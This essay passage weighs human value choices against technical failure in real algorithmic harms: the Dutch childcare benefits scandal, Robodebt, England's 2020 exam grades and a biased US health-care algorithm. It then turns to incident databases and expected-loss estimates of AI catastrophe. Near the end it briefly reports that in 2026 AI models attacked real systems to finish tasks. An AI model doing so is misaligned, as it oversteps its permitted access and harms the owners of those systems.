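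The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and by June 2021 about 42,000 people had come forward as victims. The number of children taken from affected families is less certain. The same article gives 3,104, while Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) gives "over 1,600". Neither figure shows how many of those families would otherwise have stayed together.

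All of this seems to have resulted from human choices rather than a malfunction. Somebody chose to include citizenship in the model, and the cabinet later admitted that parents with foreign or dual nationality were more likely to face investigation. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

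Different values would have prevented much more of the harm than better engineering. With the same values, a more accurate model would have found more missing signatures. Removing citizenship from the model, as Amsterdam later did with Smart Check, might have spread the investigations more evenly, but the families it picked would still have faced ruin. If a family had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share, the authorities could have asked for only the €200. Even a badly biased model would then have done far less harm. The timing supports this, since the wrongful demands began years before the authorities adopted the model.

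An inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives reached a similar view after 40 public hearings. Only one of the six main conclusions in its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), is about the use of data. In the other five, the inquiry blamed badly written laws, the treatment of mistakes as fraud, courts that ignored the results, MPs who pushed for toughness, and budget rules that rewarded officials for finding fraud "even where none existed". Amnesty International, which investigated the model specifically, still called it a "small but important" part of the scandal.

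This was a value choice, made in laws that Parliament passed, but it left little room for reasonable disagreement. People can argue about how strict to be with fraud, but taking back €10,000 over a missing signature is hard to defend. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Risk scoring has continued elsewhere, and Amnesty International (2026) lists Denmark's benefit fraud investigations and France's residence permits among its uses.

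### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software, which searched for benefit overpayments made since 2010–11. People's entitlements depended on their fortnightly earnings, but the tax records showed only annual income. The software therefore divided each person's annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

In a hypothetical case, a claimant is out of work for the first half of the year, correctly reports no income, and receives benefits for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. The software spreads the A$26,000 she earned evenly over the year, which puts her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. It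 sends her a demand for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

Averaging income over a year gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits don't have it. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by an expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme, points out that students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

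According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

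The fault resembles the wage bug in the imaginary welfare office, where software read quarterly pay as monthly without anyone knowing. Australian officials, however, had chosen averaging. The scheme continued even though tribunals ruled against averaging many times and oversight bodies held several inquiries. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

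Changing either the software or the officials' priorities would have averted the harm. Software that used fortnightly payslips would have found only real debts, and officials who cared more about whether the debts were real would have insisted on payslips. The failure was a value choice if the test is whether engineers knew a remedy, since a fix existed and the government didn't use it. But it was an unusual value choice, because people can object to inventing debts whatever they think about how generous welfare should be, even if they take the harshest view of claimants and want every overpayment recovered.

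Robodebt involved no machine learning. It made no predictions, and its central step was a division by 26 that anyone could have done with a calculator. It supports the human-choices view in one way, since it shows that a government can harm hundreds of thousands of people without AI, by automatically applying a bad rule to them. But it is no evidence against the technical camp, whose concern is that training can give a system aims that nobody chose, because nothing in Robodebt was trained. The case has lessons for policy, but it is almost no evidence that AI disasters come from bad policy.

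### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to calculate grades instead. He wanted their distribution to follow, as far as possible, "a similar profile to that in previous years".

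Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then predicted how many of each grade the school would have earned, using the school's past results and its current students' earlier exam results. If the model predicted four As for a class of 30, the top four students in the ranking got As, whatever grades the teacher had proposed.

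Ofqual didn't trust the model with very small classes. In general, students got their teachers' grades if their school had fewer than 5 students in the subject. If it had between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the teachers' grades with the model's, giving each half the weight at 10 students.

Teachers had been generous, and the model removed most of the increase:

| Share of A-level grades | A* | A or above | B or above |
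|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| Teachers' proposals, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% |
| After the model, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% |

To do this, it lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades, or about 281,000. Private schools, which often have small classes, kept more of their teachers' generous grades. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at colleges. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, replied that private schools would have gained even more from teachers' grades alone.

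Students protested, and the government abandoned its grading policy on 17 August, four days after the results came out. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that each student received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

Taylor explained the problem to MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 have a bad day in a normal year and get a B. The model had to give Bs to about 200 of them too, although none had sat an exam. Each student could reasonably say that an A was more likely. Better data might have helped to identify the weaker students, but no model could predict who would have slept badly the night before.

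In a written statement quoted in Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*, Taylor said that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. He had an interest in saying so, since Ofqual had designed the algorithm and the government had set the policy, but independent evidence supports his claim. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each had their own regulator and their own model. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that all four models failed to win public confidence, and all four countries went back to grades based on teachers' judgements. This comes close to a counterfactual test, because the result was the same even though the engineering varied. But the four models had a similar basic design, so a very different one might have done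 better.

Some of the worst cases were avoidable. An outstanding student at a school with poor past results could lose a grade because nobody there had earned it before. Ofqual had ways to spot such students, but Taylor said judging each case needed a person, so Ofqual left them to appeal. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that regulators had done little to check individual results before releasing them. Checking would have helped those students without changing the policy, but not most of the others whose grades fell.

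Changing the policy ended the immediate harm without any new engineering, but it caused problems for other people. Taylor told MPs that the affair had disrupted universities and the following year's candidates. Ministers had to choose between fairness to the students of 2020 and fairness to those who came before and after them, and even people who understood the model perfectly could disagree about that choice.

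Whether the model hurt poorer students more than richer ones depends on which grades are compared. The committee's chair cited official figures showing that the model had cut the share of poorer students getting a C or above by 10.4 percentage points, and the share of richer students by 8.3. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that richer students had lost more at A and A*.

### The health-care algorithm

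Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to help choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital to study a widely used product. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra help if the software scored them in the top 3%.

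At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while white patients with the same scores had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software put forward. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had had equal access. Nobody has counted how many people missed out on care, but the industry estimates that hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

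The software didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The software therefore treated patients who had received less care as if they needed less.

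Whether this was a malfunction depends on what the hospital wanted. If it wanted to find the sickest patients, cost was the wrong thing to predict, and the system was a technical hazard because it didn't do what its users intended. If it wanted to avoid large bills, the software worked, and a critic would have to object to the aim. Hospitals and insurers plausibly wanted both and had never needed to say which mattered more, so a doctor and an accountant could disagree about whether the software had failed.

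The remedy is just as hard to classify. Working with the manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. The change is partly engineering, and an engineer can make it in an afternoon with the same data and the same kind of model. It also requires someone to decide what "health" means. Counting chronic illnesses gives a mild thyroid problem the same weight as heart failure, and the sickest patients may not be the ones a nurse could help most. Changing the prediction target changes both the engineering and the values, so the counterfactual test, which holds one of them fixed, can't separate them here.

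Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that values and engineering are inseparable. It also shows why that view shouldn't discourage anyone from trying to fix bias. The researchers removed most of the bias they had measured without first settling what medical need is, though they couldn't remove the unequal access to care that had produced the misleading bills.

### Larger collections of risks and incidents

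Four cases are too few to estimate what share of harms comes from each kind of cause, and how each case was investigated affects which causes were found. A parliamentary inquiry questions ministers and officials, so it will mostly find political causes. AI companies examining the 2026 break-ins had training data and model transcripts, and they found technical causes. Larger collections don't depend on a few famous cases, but they have other problems.

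The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is the largest collection of possible AI risks. For its first version, Slattery and colleagues (2024) gathered 777 risks from 43 earlier lists and classified each by cause. They attributed 51% to AI systems, 34% to people, and the rest to other or unclear causes. They classed 37% as unintentional and 35% as intentional. About 65% arose after deployment and 10% before. The repository has since grown to more than 1,600 entries.

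The 51% counts risks that somebody described in a document, not how much harm AI systems cause, so it doesn't show that the technical side is right. A listed risk may never have happened, and one that ten documents mention can appear ten times. The categories also don't separate human value choices from technical hazards. The health-care software would probably count as an unintentional risk caused by AI after deployment, although a person chose to predict cost. An AI system that helps a government find dissidents, exactly as its operators wish, might count as a human-caused risk even if the AI does all the searching.

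Since 2020, the AI Incident Database has collected reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near-harm in which an AI system was allegedly involved. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The rise could mean that AI did more damage, more people used it, or journalists became more interested in it.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. Robodebt, with more than 400,000 victims, counts as one incident, and so does a single faked video of a celebrity. Weighting incidents by severity would be better, but someone would have to decide how many wrongful debts are as bad as one death.

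Databases that rely on press reports probably undercount harms that the victims can't see. Hundreds of thousands of Australians received letters demanding money, and many complained. But the Black patients whom the health-care software passed over had no reason to suspect anything, and researchers discovered the bias only because they got access to a hospital's records.

### Why past harm is a poor guide to the worst harm

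Judging by the best-documented cases, present harm from AI comes more from human decisions than from machines that nobody could control. This doesn't show that the same is true of AI risk as a whole, because a record of past harm contains mostly frequent, noticeable harms. A disaster likely to happen once in a century will usually be missing from a ten-year record, however bad it would be.

Expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, shows how much this can matter. Suppose everyday AI failures do as much harm as 10,000 deaths a year for 75 years, equivalent to 750,000 deaths in total. Suppose there is also some chance, over the same period, of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. The expected losses are equal when that chance is 750,000 divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 10,700.

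The result depends almost entirely on that chance. The second and third rows below use the median estimates of the sceptical and worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Those estimates are for existential catastrophe by 2100, which need not kill everyone, so the comparison is rough.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Compared with everyday failures |
|---|---|---|
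| 1 in a million | 8,000 | About 1% as large |
| 0.12% | 9.6 million | 13 times as large |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 2,100 times as large |

Even at the sceptics' estimate, the catastrophe has the larger expected loss. But anyone who puts its chance at one in a million can reasonably decide from the same table to work on welfare software.

The record doesn't show who is right. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one in the four years since ChatGPT appeared would be about 66%. At 1% a year, it would be 96%, so four safe years are likely at either level of risk. Ruling out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 safe years, and that assumes the systems stay the same, when they are becoming far more capable.

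Critics of such calculations object that a large enough disaster can justify almost anything, since even an invented probability gives a large number when multiplied by eight billion lives. They are right that the multiplication isn't evidence for the probability, so someone who claims a 1% chance needs other reasons for it. The objection is a weaker reason to ignore the problem, because treating the chance as zero is also an estimate.

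The calculation also doesn't divide the risk by cause. To decide whether the main danger is technical, someone who accepted the 20% estimate would still need to know how much of it came from uncontrollable systems and how much from people misusing controllable ones.

Near misses are probably the best evidence available. The 2026 break-ins showed that models would attack real systems to finish a task, which no one could have learned from the earlier record of biased scores and false debts. But it is hard to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from near misses alone. Aviation regulators can estimate how often a near collision becomes a crash because they have records of both. For AI, there are records only of near misses, and people disagree about how close those incidents came to catastrophe.
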